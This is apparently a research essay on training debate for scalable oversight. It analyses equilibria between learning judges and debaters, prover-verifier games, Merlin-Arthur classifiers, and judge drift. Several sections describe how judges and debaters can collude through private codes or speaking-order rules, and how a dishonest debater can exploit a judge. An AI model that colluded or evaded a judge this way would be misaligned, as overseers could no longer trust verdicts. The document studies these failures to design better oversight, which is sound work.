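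The debaters could instead randomise between whole policies, with the judge retrained after each draw. In equilibrium, H would choose evidence with probability 7/9 and D with probability 8/9, giving p = 31/36, or about 0.861. H and the judge could guarantee the same payoff with a shared random signal, and retraining has a similar effect because it lets the judge adapt to the policy H is using. But if each debater mixes evidence and flourish within a single policy, the judge can adapt only to the mixture. The game then has no equilibrium, because H always has a pure policy at least as good as any mixture, and whichever pure policy H picks, D has a best response that makes H want to switch.

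Debaters who respond only to the current judge do not cycle but stay at whichever equilibrium they have reached. To leave the evidence equilibrium, H would have to switch to flourish while the judge still checks evidence, which would cut p from 0.85 to 0.30. Retraining the judge would later make the switch worthwhile, but H's current reward does not reflect that.

The order of updates can still decide which equilibrium the run reaches, because the learner that updates first adapts to the other's current behavior. Suppose both debaters start by presenting evidence and the judge starts by following flourish. If the researchers retrain the judge first, it learns to check, and the run settles at the evidence equilibrium. If they train the debaters first, both learn flourish, and retraining the judge afterward doesn't change it. Training the debaters first is better if H starts with flourish and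 the judge starts by checking, because the debaters then learn to present evidence, whereas retraining the judge first teaches it to follow flourish.

*Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) describes a system that detects scam videos through debate, in which the judge is trained after the debater. The researchers split the training videos in two, trained a debater on each half, and had it produce debates about the other half. The judge learned from these debates, so it saw a trained debater's arguments about videos new to that debater. It also learned from debates written by a teacher model and, for a quarter of the videos, from examples with no debate. A separate, untrained model selected the debates from which the debater learned. The debater therefore could not adapt to the trained judge, which prevented a cycle of each adapting to the other.

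### Eight orders of play

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, analysed the order of play in a simpler game with one learned verifier, which acts as the judge, and one prover, which is like a debater with no opponent. The verifier answers a yes-or-no question, and its loss is −log of the probability it assigns to the correct answer. The prover always argues for yes, and its loss is −log of the probability the verifier assigns to yes. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the correct answer is yes and tries to mislead it when the correct answer is no.

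The researchers wanted a verification rule that is complete, meaning some prover can get every true claim accepted, and sound, meaning no prover can get a false claim accepted. They varied who commits first and when the players learn the question, which gives eight orders of play.

| Order | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
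|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier first, before the question is known (two orders) | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both at once, then the question | Yes | No | The players fail to coordinate |
| Prover, then verifier, then the question | No | No | The prover withholds information |
| Verifier learns the question before choosing its rule (four orders) | No | No | The verifier just adopts the right answer as its rule |

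These results are theorems, but they assume that some deterministic rule available to the verifier is complete and sound. The verifier-first result follows because a verifier using any flawed rule could switch to the complete and sound one, knowing that the prover would respond with correct proofs. In simultaneous play, the verifier cannot count on that response. As in the flourish equilibrium, both players can get stuck. If the verifier ignores every message, the prover has no reason to send informative ones, and the verifier then has no reason to start paying attention.

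Prover-first play fails because a prover that expects the verifier to adapt minimizes its loss by sending no useful information. Suppose half of the answers are yes. If the prover's messages reveal the answer, the verifier accepts every true claim and rejects every false one, and the prover's logarithmic loss is infinite on the rejected claims. If the prover always sends the same uninformative message, the verifier can do no better than assign each answer probability one half, so the prover's loss is only log 2 per question. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation strategy of spreading so much bad information that nobody can tell what is true.

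The failure does not carry over directly to debate. If the reward were the probability of acceptance, which is closer to what debaters usually receive, the prover would average one half whether it revealed or hid the answer, so it would have no reason to prefer hiding it. More importantly, debate has a second debater. D may gain when the verdict becomes 50/50, but H loses, so H has a reason to give the judge information.

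### Why foresight matters

Anil and colleagues also asked where gradient descent would lead in a game where the question is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The prover sees the bit and wants the verifier to guess 1. It can always send an ambiguous message, but it can send "1" only if the bit is 1 and "0" only if the bit is 0, so the message "1" proves that the bit is 1.

Let a be the probability that the prover sends the proof when the bit is 1, and b the probability that it sends "0" when the bit is 0. Apart from a small smoothing term, a fully adapted verifier responds to an ambiguous message by guessing 1 with probability

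q = (1 − a) / (2 − a − b),

which is the share of ambiguous messages sent when the bit is 1.

A prover that treats q as fixed will send the proof whenever it can, because the proof is more convincing than an ambiguous message. When the bit is 0, it will send an ambiguous message rather than reveal the bit. As a rises toward 1, q falls toward 0, so the verifier learns to treat an ambiguous message as a sign that the bit is 0. Apart from the smoothing, the verifier then answers every question correctly. Anil and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches this outcome from any starting point at which the prover sends each permitted message with nonzero probability.

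If the prover takes into account how q depends on a and b, the outcome is the opposite. Every proof it sends makes its ambiguous messages less convincing, so it learns to send only ambiguous messages. With a smoothing coefficient of 0.05, its combined loss for one question of each kind is about 3.14 if it sends the proof when it can and an ambiguous message otherwise, and 1.39 if it always sends an ambiguous message. Anil and colleagues proved that gradient descent also leads to always sending ambiguous messages when the prover anticipates the verifier's response.

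The verifier adapts equally well in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether the prover anticipates the verifier's response. The convergence proof for the good outcome assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, which makes the verifier a follower. This is consistent with the theorem that the verifier should lead, because a follower is safe in this game if the prover does not plan around its response. A debate with a fast-learning judge has the same protection as long as the debaters learn only from the current judge's verdicts.

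### The limits of the verifier-first result

Hammond and Adam-Day showed that the verifier-first result depends heavily on its assumptions. They call a proof system valid if the verifier's worst-case chance of rejecting a true claim and its worst-case chance of accepting a false one, whatever the prover does, add up to less than 1. They consider the same protocol, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier decides, and show that for some decision problems that have a valid proof system, being a verifier-led equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity (Proposition 7).

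The earlier theorem required a deterministic verification rule that never makes either kind of error, which excludes much of what makes interactive proofs powerful. Any problem with a valid proof system whose verifier never accepts a false claim is in NP, and deterministic verifiers can handle only NP problems. Interactive proofs reach PSPACE, the larger class in the 2018 analogy, by letting the verifier use randomness and accepting some risk of error.

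When errors are unavoidable, a verifier that minimises its average loss may sacrifice rare questions to do better on common ones. Suppose it can choose between two rules. Rule A answers every question correctly with probability 0.7, whatever the prover does. Rule B is always right on the 90 percent of questions that are common, but the rare questions all concern false claims, and a prover can get Rule B to accept every one. A verifier scored on accuracy will commit to Rule B, which is 90 percent accurate compared with 70 percent for Rule A, even though only Rule A gives a valid proof system.

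Hammond and Adam-Day restored the correspondence by changing the game so that the prover and verifier exchange several messages, and their losses depend on the verifier's worst errors on true and false claims instead of its average error. They proved that this game's approximate verifier-led equilibria are exactly the valid proof systems. Training for the worst case is harder because a dataset may not contain the worst case. One option is to add an adversary that searches for questions the verifier gets wrong, choosing them after the verifier and prover have committed to their strategies.

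The 0.85 that a committed judge gets in the evidence-flourish example is also an average, so there could still be a class of questions on which D always wins.

### Update ratios and learning rates

A judge could also learn to lead by gradient descent. Write θ_J and θ_D for the parameters of the judge and debaters, L for the judge's loss, and θ_D* for the debaters' best response to the judge. The leader's gradient is

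dL/dθ_J = ∂L/∂θ_J + (∂θ_D*/∂θ_J)ᵀ ∂L/∂θ_D.

Ordinary training uses only the first term, which treats the debaters as fixed. The second term accounts for how they will respond. For one prover and one verifier, Hammond and Adam-Day cite a proof that a method of this kind converges locally, with high probability, if the prover learns much faster than the verifier. However, computing the second term requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which is impractical for a large prover. An approximation called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) needs less computation because it replaces the inverse with a learning rate, but it may fail to converge.

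Anil and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for Nash equilibria, since every verifier-led equilibrium in their setting is also a Nash equilibrium. They updated the prover and verifier alternately, then froze the verifier and trained the prover further to see if the prover could fool it. In the single-bit game, the frozen verifier made no errors. In a harder game, where the prover directs the verifier to part of an image, the frozen verifier accepted no false claims from the retrained prover, and its precision was 0.99 against messages optimised directly to convince it. Verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers failed these tests. The image results come from the best checkpoint of the best of four runs, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training.

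Freezing the judge in this way can show that debaters can exploit its rule, but not that a better rule was available. In the flourish equilibrium, the debaters could train against the frozen judge indefinitely and its accuracy would stay at 0.55. Anil and colleagues did not have this problem, because no verifier can be better than one that makes no errors. To find out whether a better rule exists in debate, researchers would also have to train debaters against other frozen judges and compare the results.

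The update ratios in these experiments came from trial and error. For the single-bit game, Anil and colleagues tried 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 verifier updates per prover update and found that five made training more stable. The image game worked just as well with one verifier update per prover update. When the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75 percent in that game, they increased the prover's updates to as many as 15 per verifier update.

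The paper describes such choices as helpful but not essential. Extra verifier updates made the verifier less likely to ignore the prover's messages early in training. Training the prover on the task beforehand served a similar purpose by making its first messages informative, but too much of this training made the results worse in the image game. The five-to-one ratio does not come from a theorem. The convergence proof for the single-bit game requires the verifier to learn much faster than the prover but does not specify how much faster, while the method for finding verifier-led equilibria requires the prover to learn much faster.

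The self-play version of the evidence-flourish example shows why no ratio is always safe. As before, the model presents evidence with probability x and gains 1.45j − 0.80 from doing so when the judge checks with probability j. The judge's gain from checking is 0.05x² + 0.35x − 0.05. Suppose both follow these gradients continuously:

| Starting point | Equal learning rates | Judge learns 20 times as fast |
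|---|---|---|
| x = 0.05, j = 0.70 | Evidence equilibrium | Flourish equilibrium |
| x = 0.30, j = 0.40 | Flourish equilibrium | Evidence equilibrium |

In the first row, the judge starts out checking often enough to make presenting evidence worthwhile, but the debaters present too little evidence to make checking worthwhile. A fast judge stops checking before the debaters learn to present evidence. In the second row, the debaters start out presenting enough evidence to make checking worthwhile, and a fast judge learns to check before they stop. Speeding up the judge therefore helps when the debaters start with good habits, but hurts when only the judge does.

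### More than two learners

*Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) proves that if two players with two actions each follow the gradient of their expected payoffs, either their strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or their average payoffs converge to those of one. A cycle between such players therefore does limited harm. The theorem does not cover a debate with a learning judge, because even the simplest example has three learners.

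Gradient learning does not generally converge to a Nash equilibrium, however many players there are. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (2019), which studies learners that each have their own rate, notes that they may instead follow periodic orbits or behave chaotically. When learners minimise different losses, one learner's improvement can change the direction in which another should move, so they may circle instead of settling, whereas learners with a shared loss would move downhill together.

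Stronger guarantees exist for games with special structure. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) recounts Rosen's 1965 result that in concave or monotone games, with any number of players, the Nash equilibria all attract gradient learners. Such games have either a single equilibrium or a continuum of them. The evidence-flourish example has two separate strict equilibria, so Rosen's result does not apply to it.

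Unfortunately, a run in the example that starts near the flourish equilibrium will provably return to it, whatever the learning rates, provided the steps are small enough. Both equilibria are strict, so a player who deviates alone does worse, and would still do worse if the others had deviated slightly. Close to either equilibrium, all three gradients therefore point back toward it.

These theorems assume that the learners follow exact gradients, but language-model training estimates gradients from samples. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* also estimates them this way, using reinforcement learning in a game where an estimator evaluates competing provers. Anil and colleagues call for more work on how provers and verifiers behave near, but not at, equilibrium, and warn that deploying a system before it reaches equilibrium could lead to unexpected behaviour.

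## Collusion between the judge and the debaters

Judge-debater collusion is a stable pattern in which the judge and one or both debaters earn their rewards through verdicts that do not depend on the truth. The judge earns 0.55 at the flourish equilibrium, less than the 0.85 it would earn at the evidence equilibrium. In some other equilibria, the verdicts are just as poor, but the judge earns the maximum possible reward.

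A pattern is stable if no learner can raise its own reward by changing its strategy alone. A verdict does not depend on the truth if the judge bases it on something that chance or either debater could have produced regardless of which answer was right, such as the speaking order or a catchphrase. Such verdicts can still be correct. A judge who follows a catchphrase is always right as long as only the debater for the true answer uses it, but would choose the false answer if only the other debater used it.

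This definition does not require intent. Training reinforces whatever preceded a high reward, so the learners can collude without a plan and without any way to communicate except the transcript. Some of the clearest examples come from small networks that pick words out of beer reviews.

| Pattern | Who gains | Effect of retraining the judge on its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Judge exploitation | A debater, at the judge's expense | Corrects the error, if the judge can learn to recognise it |
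| Agreement between debaters | Both debaters | Leaves their shared interest in place |
| Judge-debater collusion | The judge and one or both debaters | None, because no change of rule would pay the judge more |

Debaters can exploit a frozen judge, for example when a critic learns objections that the judge wrongly accepts. But a frozen judge cannot collude, because reward doesn't change its behavior. Opposed rewards keep the debaters from cooperating with each other, but they don't rule out collusion with a trained judge, because the judge's reward is separate from the total that the debaters split.

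### What the judge earns its reward for

Whether the judge and the debaters gain from colluding depends on how researchers reward the judge. If they reward it for matching labels of the correct answers, verdicts unrelated to the truth earn no more than guessing, and the judge can improve by using anything in the transcript that correlates with the correct answer. But the honest debater could still collude with the judge by marking the true answer with a meaningless sign that the judge learns to look for, and both would earn full rewards even though the debate contained no reasons.

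A judge can instead be rewarded for agreeing with human verdicts. Suppose people side with the more fluent speech in 80 percent of debates and with the true answer in 60 percent. A judge that always picks the more fluent speaker earns an average reward of 0.80, compared with 0.60 for a judge that always picks the true answer. The judge and the fluent debater both gain from the human error. This reward discourages purely private signals, because a signal that people ignore doesn't help predict their verdicts, but it encourages the judge to use any cue that sways people.

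Rewarding the judge for agreeing with another model works the same way if that model is frozen, except that the judge copies the model's errors. If the other model is also learning and both are rewarded for agreeing, the reward is not tied to any fixed standard, and the two judges could earn it every time by always picking the longer speech.

Researchers without labels might also reward a judge for being sure of its verdicts or for repeating them. If the judge gives the first speaker probability q, a simple confidence reward is the larger of q and 1 − q, which ranges from 0.5 to 1. A consistency reward could be the share of sampled votes that agree with the majority. A judge can earn the maximum under both by applying any rule with complete certainty.

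### A judge that always names the first speaker

A judge with the confidence reward could name the first speaker as the winner in every debate, with complete certainty. The researchers choose the speaking order at random, so H would win exactly the half of the debates in which it speaks first. Its chance of winning would be 0.5 whatever either debater says.

None of the three learners can do better by changing alone. The judge already earns the highest possible reward, 1. The honest debater, H, cannot win more debates with better evidence because the judge ignores it, and the dishonest debater, D, cannot win more with better rhetoric. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the judge is right half of the time.

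Compared with the evidence equilibrium, D's reward rises from 0.15 to 0.5, and H's falls from 0.85 to 0.5. The judge may gain too. If it followed the evidence and reported its uncertainty accurately, its average confidence would be 0.85, so its confidence reward would be lower than the 1 it would earn by naming the first speaker. A judge that followed the evidence and claimed to be certain would also earn 1, but the reward would not favor that rule. The judge can see the speaking order from the first debate, while learning to read evidence takes longer.

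The usual training statistics would look healthy. The debaters' win rates would be even, as expected in self-play, and the judge would be confident and consistent. But the debaters' rewards would no longer depend on their arguments, so training would not systematically push them in any direction.

Comparing the verdicts with labels of the correct answers would expose a judge that decides by speaking order. Reversing the order of the speeches would too, because the verdict would flip. But if the researchers then reward the judge for giving the same verdict in both orders, it could switch to naming whichever answer comes first in the alphabet, which passes that test and is no more accurate.

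### Private codes between a selector and a predictor

Researchers have seen two networks learn to coordinate through meaningless signals in selective rationalization, a method for explaining a text classifier's predictions. One network, the selector, picks a few words from a text, and the other, the predictor, classifies the text from those words alone. Both are rewarded for correct predictions, and the researchers treat the chosen words as the explanation. The selector resembles a debater with no opponent, and the predictor resembles a judge trained on labels.

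Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, pointed out that the selector and predictor can predict perfectly without explaining anything. The selector could show the first word of every text in one class and the last word of every text in the other, and the predictor could tell the class from the word's position alone. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, give a similar example in which the selector shows a comma for one class and a full stop for the other, and they describe the two networks as colluding. Both papers call the result degeneration.

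Yu and colleagues ran an experiment to confirm that this happens in practice. They trained an existing selector and predictor on short reviews of a beer's appearance and penalised selections that were too long. The selector tended to choose colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most of these reviews begin by describing the colour, so the two networks could use some colours to signal a positive review and others to signal a negative one. Yu and colleagues treat this as a sign of degeneration rather than proof, since a beer's colour could have some real bearing on the rating. The accuracy figures support their reading, as the selector and predictor reached 76.4 percent on reviews outside the training set, while a classifier given the full text reached 82.3 percent.

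The problem grew worse when the selector had more information. In another design, Yu and colleagues gave the selector a classifier's prediction based on the whole text, so it had a strong hint of the answer before choosing any words. On longer beer reviews, with a tenth of the words selected, the predictor's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 87.1 percent. But the share of chosen words that human annotators had marked as relevant fell from 86.1 to 68.4 percent.

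The remedy was to add a third network that predicts the label from the words the selector leaves out. The selector's reward is higher when the predictor succeeds and the third network fails, so it has to select the informative words rather than leave them out. With this addition, the selected words' match with human annotations rose from 68.4 to 85.7 percent, and the predictor's accuracy fell by only about one point.

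On the short reviews, a network given the words that the better-informed selector left out predicted the label correctly 85.8 percent of the time, compared with 83.1 percent for random selection. The selector had therefore left out useful words slightly more often than random selection would. Adding the third network to training cut the accuracy on the leftover words to 73.6 percent.

### Why a rival should break the code

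Yu and colleagues counter collusion with a third network that reads what the selector leaves out. In debate, a rival can counter it by sending the same signal. Suppose H marks every true answer with some phrase, and the judge sides with whoever uses it. D loses whenever it omits the phrase, so it has a reason to copy it. Once both debaters use the phrase, the judge can no longer tell them apart by it and has to rely on something else.

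Let c be the share of debates in which D copies the mark, and let g be the judge's accuracy when both debaters show it. H then wins with probability 1 − c(1 − g), and D with probability c(1 − g). If g is below 1, D wins more often the more it copies. If both debaters still present evidence, so that g = 0.85, accuracy falls from 1 to 0.85 as D learns to copy the mark in every debate. If they have stopped presenting evidence because the mark was deciding every debate, g could be 0.5, and accuracy would then fall to chance. A drop in the judge's accuracy during training can therefore mean that a code is breaking down, in which case the high accuracy before the drop was not a sign of good judging.

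Chang and colleagues proved a version of this argument. For positive reviews, their game has one selector that works on positive reviews and a rival that works on negative ones. Both try to convince a judge network that their words come from a positive review. The rival's best strategy is to use each word as often as the honest selector does, up to the limit of how often the word occurs in negative reviews:

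rival's use of a word = min(honest selector's use of it, its frequency in negative reviews).

Suppose 90 percent of both positive and negative reviews contain a comma, and the honest selector shows one in 60 percent of cases. The rival can match that rate, so the judge learns nothing from seeing a comma. But if "excellent" occurs in 30 percent of positive reviews and 5 percent of negative ones, and the honest selector shows it whenever possible, the rival can show it only 5 percent of the time. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a judge who sees "excellent" should be 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86 percent, confident that the review is positive. The honest selector therefore does best by choosing words that are more common in positive reviews.

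The proof assumes that words occur independently, which isn't true of real text. In experiments, the words chosen by this method matched human annotations better than those chosen by the cooperative pair on five of six aspects of beer and hotel reviews. The exception was beer aroma, where the match was 50.3 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for the cooperative pair. Chang and colleagues suggest that the annotated passages on aroma often mix praise and criticism. Their comparison measures agreement with people, so it doesn't directly show whether any code had formed or disappeared.

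Competition also doesn't prevent a selector from choosing genuine but misleading evidence. For one review that was positive about a beer's appearance, the honest selector chose a passage about its frothy, long-lasting head. The competing selector chose "really light body like water", which was in the review but described how the beer felt in the mouth.

### The Merlin-Arthur version

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a code would appear and collapse. The classifier, Arthur, sees only a piece of an image. Merlin selects pieces to help Arthur name the right class, and Morgana selects pieces to make Arthur name the wrong one. Arthur does not know who sent the piece and may answer "Don't know!".

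Their illustration uses pictures of boats and islands, all of which contain sea and sky. Merlin could show sea for every boat and sky for every island, and Arthur would learn this code. Morgana could then show sky from a boat picture, and Arthur would call it an island. To avoid such errors, Arthur learns to answer "Don't know!" to both sea and sky. Merlin's code then stops working, so Merlin has to show the boat or the island itself.

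A code of this kind formed in an experiment on census records. Wäldchen and colleagues trained Arthur to accept only men's records, allowed Merlin to reveal one entry from each record, and penalised Merlin for revealing the person's sex. When they trained Arthur without accounting for Morgana, Merlin revealed the education entry for men and the working hours for women. Arthur could tell the person's sex from which entry Merlin revealed, whatever the entry contained.

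When Arthur's training put a weight of about two thirds on resisting Morgana, the code no longer gave an advantage. Merlin went back to revealing the sex openly under the same penalty. When the penalty was about three times as large, Merlin hid the sex, and accuracy fell to 45 percent, close to chance.

For this experiment, Wäldchen and colleagues had removed the entries for marital status and family relationship, which correlate strongly with sex. Merlin could otherwise have used them to convey a person's sex. Morgana can break an arbitrary code because she can send the same signals as Merlin. A real correlation in the data is harder to fake, even if the researchers did not want Arthur to rely on it.

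### When copying fails

The copying argument assumes that D can always produce the mark. In free text this is nearly always true, because either debater can write any phrase. It is less often true when the debaters must draw on a fixed source. In the story debates of Arnesen and colleagues, for example, D cannot quote a kind of passage that the story does not contain.

Wäldchen and colleagues show how far this can go with a set of 14 images in two classes. In the first class, six images each contain a different fish, and a seventh contains all six of the fruits. In the second class, six images each contain a different fruit, and a seventh contains all six fish. Each fish and each fruit appears in exactly one image of each class, so no single item indicates the class. Merlin can nevertheless show Arthur a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, which lets Arthur classify six of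 the seven images in each class correctly. The strategy fails only on the two images with six items, which are also the only ones where Morgana can find a misleading item.

They call this property of a dataset asymmetric feature correlation and measure it with a number, κ, which is 6 here. The argument also assumes that D is good at finding signals to copy. They measure this with α, Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's on items that contain a feature Merlin uses. If Merlin fails to convince Arthur of the truth at a rate of at most ε_c in each class, and Morgana fools Arthur at a rate of at most ε_s, then for two equally common classes

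precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/α).

Precision here is the average chance that another item containing the feature Merlin showed belongs to the same class. For the fish and fruit, α is 1 and both error rates are 1/7, which gives a lower bound on precision of about 0.36, while the true precision is 0.5.

The bound shows why good results against a weak opponent prove little. With measured error rates of ε_c = 0.05 and ε_s = 0.02, and κ = 1, the features have a precision of at least 93 percent if Morgana is as effective as Merlin (α = 1). With the same error rates, the guarantee drops to 78 percent if α is 0.1, and to 44 percent, which is worse than a coin toss, if α is 0.02. So if D rarely fools the judge, the judge may be sound, or D may be bad at copying.

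Both numbers are hard to determine. Wäldchen and colleagues say they cannot currently confirm whether a dataset has a small κ, but they conjecture that exploiting a large κ would be computationally hard for Merlin. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, they assumed that κ and α were moderate, and their bound always stayed below the measured precision. This is some evidence for the assumption on simple data. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which adapts the method to features that represent concepts, also assumes that κ is bounded.

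D must also be able to learn the code. If the debaters speak in turn, D can read H's mark before replying. If they write at the same time, D has to produce the mark by chance often enough for training to reinforce it. H had to do the same, so D should usually be able to discover any mark that H could. The exception is a mark that comes naturally to H and the judge but not to D, such as a pattern of word choice that two models share because they had similar training. Self-play removes this exception because both roles use the same parameters. It also speeds up copying, because a winning phrase earns the same reward on either side of the question, and a model that learns the phrase while defending true answers will tend to use it for false ones too.

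Finally, competition between the debaters breaks a code only if the judge's reward falls when the code stops working, which leads the judge to abandon it. A judge rewarded for matching labels loses reward as D copies the mark, because its accuracy falls. But a judge rewarded for confidence can keep its reward when both debaters show the mark, by picking the winner by speaking order and remaining just as confident. D cannot defeat this new rule by copying, because it cannot copy the advantage of having spoken first.

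### A code that survives debate

In Merlin-Arthur classification, Arthur reads a single message without knowing who sent it, whereas a debate judge reads both sides together. Wäldchen and colleagues constructed an example in which a convention survives competition because of this difference.

The items are pairs of numbers. (3, 4) belongs to class A, and (3, 2) and (5, 4) belong to class B. Each debater may show one number from the pair, in its true position. A 3 in first place could come from (3, 4) or (3, 2), and a 4 in second place could come from (3, 4) or (5, 4), so neither number alone identifies the class. But suppose H always shows the smaller number, and the judge picks the pair with the largest sum from those that fit everything shown. The judge is then right in every case. For (3, 4), H shows the 3, and the judge infers (3, 4) instead of (3, 2). D can't change this answer by repeating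 the 3, saying nothing, or showing the 4, which completes the pair.

If the judge had to evaluate each number separately, no strategy could bring both kinds of error below one third. Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that debate would need stronger conditions on the judge or the data to support guarantees like theirs. They want the features shown to explain the decision, so for them the example is a failure, though it would satisfy someone who only wants correct verdicts. It also does not count as collusion as defined above. D can only show numbers that are there, so it cannot defeat the convention, and the verdict still depends on the truth.

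The third network of Yu and colleagues can also fail. Wäldchen and colleagues describe four film reviews in which the selector uses the word "The" to tell the predictor to reverse the meaning of "good" or "bad". The predictor classifies every review correctly, but each selection and each set of leftover words occurs once in each class, so the third network can do no better than chance, which is the outcome the selector is rewarded for. Wäldchen and colleagues don't claim that this is likely in practice.

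### Collaborative and adversarial training compared

Anil and colleagues used the single-bit game and the image game described earlier to test what happens when the verifier trains without an opponent. They rewarded the prover for getting the verifier to the correct answer, rather than for arguing yes regardless of the truth. In the image game, each 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares contains a 3-by-3 plus sign. The verifier sees only part of the grid and has to determine the plus sign's colour.

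In the stress tests described earlier, the adversarially trained verifiers kept a precision of at least 0.99. The collaboratively trained verifiers had a precision of 0.0 in both tasks, against both retrained provers and directly optimised messages. All the verifiers had a recall of 1.0, meaning they accepted every true claim.

Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, so it cannot be zero for a verifier that accepts true claims. The paper's captions label the same figure specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. If that label is right, the collaboratively trained verifiers accepted every false claim they were given. They had never needed to tell honest messages from dishonest ones, because their prover had no reason to send dishonest ones.

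Anil and colleagues also warn that high accuracy during adversarial training can be misleading. The verifier may have learned the prover's "tell", an irrelevant feature of its messages that happens to correlate with the label. A tell is a private code that benefits only the verifier, and it works only until the prover stops producing it. Freezing the verifier and continuing to train the prover removes this advantage.

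The experiment compares having an opponent with having none, so it does not show how strong an opponent has to be. Both tasks were also small and had reliable rules for checking the answer. A debate judge may have no such rule to rely on once D has copied the code.

### Favouring one debater

A judge that always names the first speaker as the winner gives neither debater a lasting advantage, because the speaking order is random. To favour one debater consistently, a judge has to recognise it. In Hammond and Adam-Day's messaging games, agents know who belongs to a channel but not which member sent a message, so a judge could tell two provers on the same channel apart only by what they write.

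Some debate formats show the judge which debater has which role. In the mathematics debates of Kenton and colleagues, Alice always writes the solution and Bob always writes the critique. A judge trained with them could learn to vote for Alice every time. Alice would then win with any answer, and Bob would get zero reward for any critique, so he could not learn to write better ones. If the judge were rewarded for confidence, voting for Alice with full confidence would get it the maximum reward, so training would not push it to stop.

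Even labels might not prevent this. If Alice is right on 80 percent of the problems, a judge that always votes for her is 80 percent accurate. Training would break this habit only if Bob's current critiques already allowed the judge to do better, and his critiques would not improve while the judge ignored them. This is the same kind of trap as the flourish equilibrium. Balancing the training set so that Alice is right half of the time would reduce the accuracy of always voting for her to 50 percent, and even weak critiques could then help the judge do better.

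If the roles are hidden, a judge could favour a style instead. Suppose two separately trained models debate and each defends the true answer half the time. A judge that always sides with the first model's style makes that model win every debate and is right half the time. Training then rewards the second model for imitating that style, and the favouritism disappears if the imitation succeeds. In self-play, the two copies of the model already have much the same style, so a judge can favour only something that differs between them, such as their instructions or speaking order.

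### When judge and debaters share weights

The two debaters' rewards always add up to 1, so if one model plays both debaters and the judge, only the judge's reward can raise its total. If the judge is rewarded for confidence, the total rises under any rule that makes the verdict certain. If the judge is rewarded for accuracy, the total rises when the true answer wins, even if it wins because the model argues badly for the false one.

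Much then depends on how the researchers assign credit. If they train every word on the total reward, D loses its incentive to oppose H. If they train D's speeches only on D's reward, D still has an incentive to copy a winning mark, and it already has access to any code the judge has learned. Chang and colleagues used the second arrangement, with one network playing both the honest selector and its rival and the true label determining which role it played. They still regarded the two roles as distinct players because each had its own objective. However, their judge was a separate network.

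Crediting the judge and the debater separately does not remove all the effects of sharing parameters between them. When training makes a winning phrase more likely in the debater's speeches, it changes parameters that the judge also uses, and the judge may come to find the phrase more convincing. The experiments with co-trained judges below therefore include those in which one model plays every role.

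### Language-model debate

The evidence for private codes described here comes from small classifiers, not from language-model debate. Neither Arnesen and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues report collusion between the judge and the debaters, but both groups froze the judge, so their experiments could not have produced any. It is still unknown how often, if at all, a judge that learns would collude with the debaters in language-model debate.

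Testing for collusion would take more than one method. The stress test of Anil and colleagues would detect a private mark, because a debater trained against the frozen judge would learn to use the mark for false answers, and the judge's accuracy would fall. The test would miss a judge that always picks the first speaker, as it would miss the flourish equilibrium, because accuracy would stay at 50 percent however long the debaters trained. Detecting the first-speaker rule requires either labels or a comparison of the judge's verdicts when the same speeches are presented in both orders.

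## How a learning judge comes to rely on exploitable cues

A judge can come to rely on the wrong cues without any private code. A judge trained on current debates learns whichever cues separate right answers from wrong ones in those debates, and the debaters then learn to produce more of those cues. Judge drift is the resulting change in the judge's own decision rule, toward cues that stop indicating which answer is right.

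A frozen judge can also lose accuracy, as reward models do in RLHF, but its rule for judging debates stays the same while the debates change. Researchers therefore can't tell from falling accuracy alone whether the judge has drifted.

To separate the two, write θ for the judge's parameters and φ for the debaters'. The debaters produce transcripts x, each with a correct side y, from a distribution D(φ). The judge's loss is

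L(θ, φ) = the average of −log p_θ(y | x) over debates drawn from D(φ).

If the judge moves from θ₀ to θ₁ while the debaters move from φ₀ to φ₁, its loss changes by

[L(θ₀, φ₁) − L(θ₀, φ₀)] + [L(θ₁, φ₁) − L(θ₀, φ₁)].

The first bracket compares the old judge on new and old debates, so it measures the change in the debates. The second compares the new judge with the old one on the same new debates, so it measures the change in the judge's rule. The second bracket is always zero for a frozen judge. Researchers can estimate both if they save old copies of the judge and have labels for the new debates.

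### The feedback loop

The debaters enter the judge's loss only through D(φ). Because they trained against earlier versions of θ, the judge's past rules helped to produce the debates it now learns from. The loop runs as follows:

1. The judge gives weight to any feature that predicts the label in current debates, whether or not it has anything to do with the truth.
2. Both debaters learn to produce more of that feature, because it raises the reward of whoever shows it.
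3. Once the debater for the false answer shows the feature as often as its opponent, the feature no longer predicts the label, and the judge's accuracy falls.
4. When the judge retrains on enough fresh labels, it drops the feature and takes up whatever predicts best in the new debates. If it has few labels, or if the labels are its own verdicts, it may keep the old feature.

As with private codes, the third step depends on whether the debater for the false answer can copy the feature. If it cannot, the same loop can teach the judge a good standard, as Bowman hoped. But the judge cannot identify in advance which features will stay predictive, and a feature that is easy to fake may be the best predictor until a debater fakes it.

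Small samples make the fourth step unreliable. With 50 freshly labeled debates, a worthless cue agrees with the label in at least 28 of them about a quarter of the time. If the judge can choose among 20 independent worthless cues, there is about an 88 percent chance that at least one agrees with the label in 30 or more debates. The judge may therefore replace one bad cue with another that matched the labels by chance.

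### An example with longer arguments

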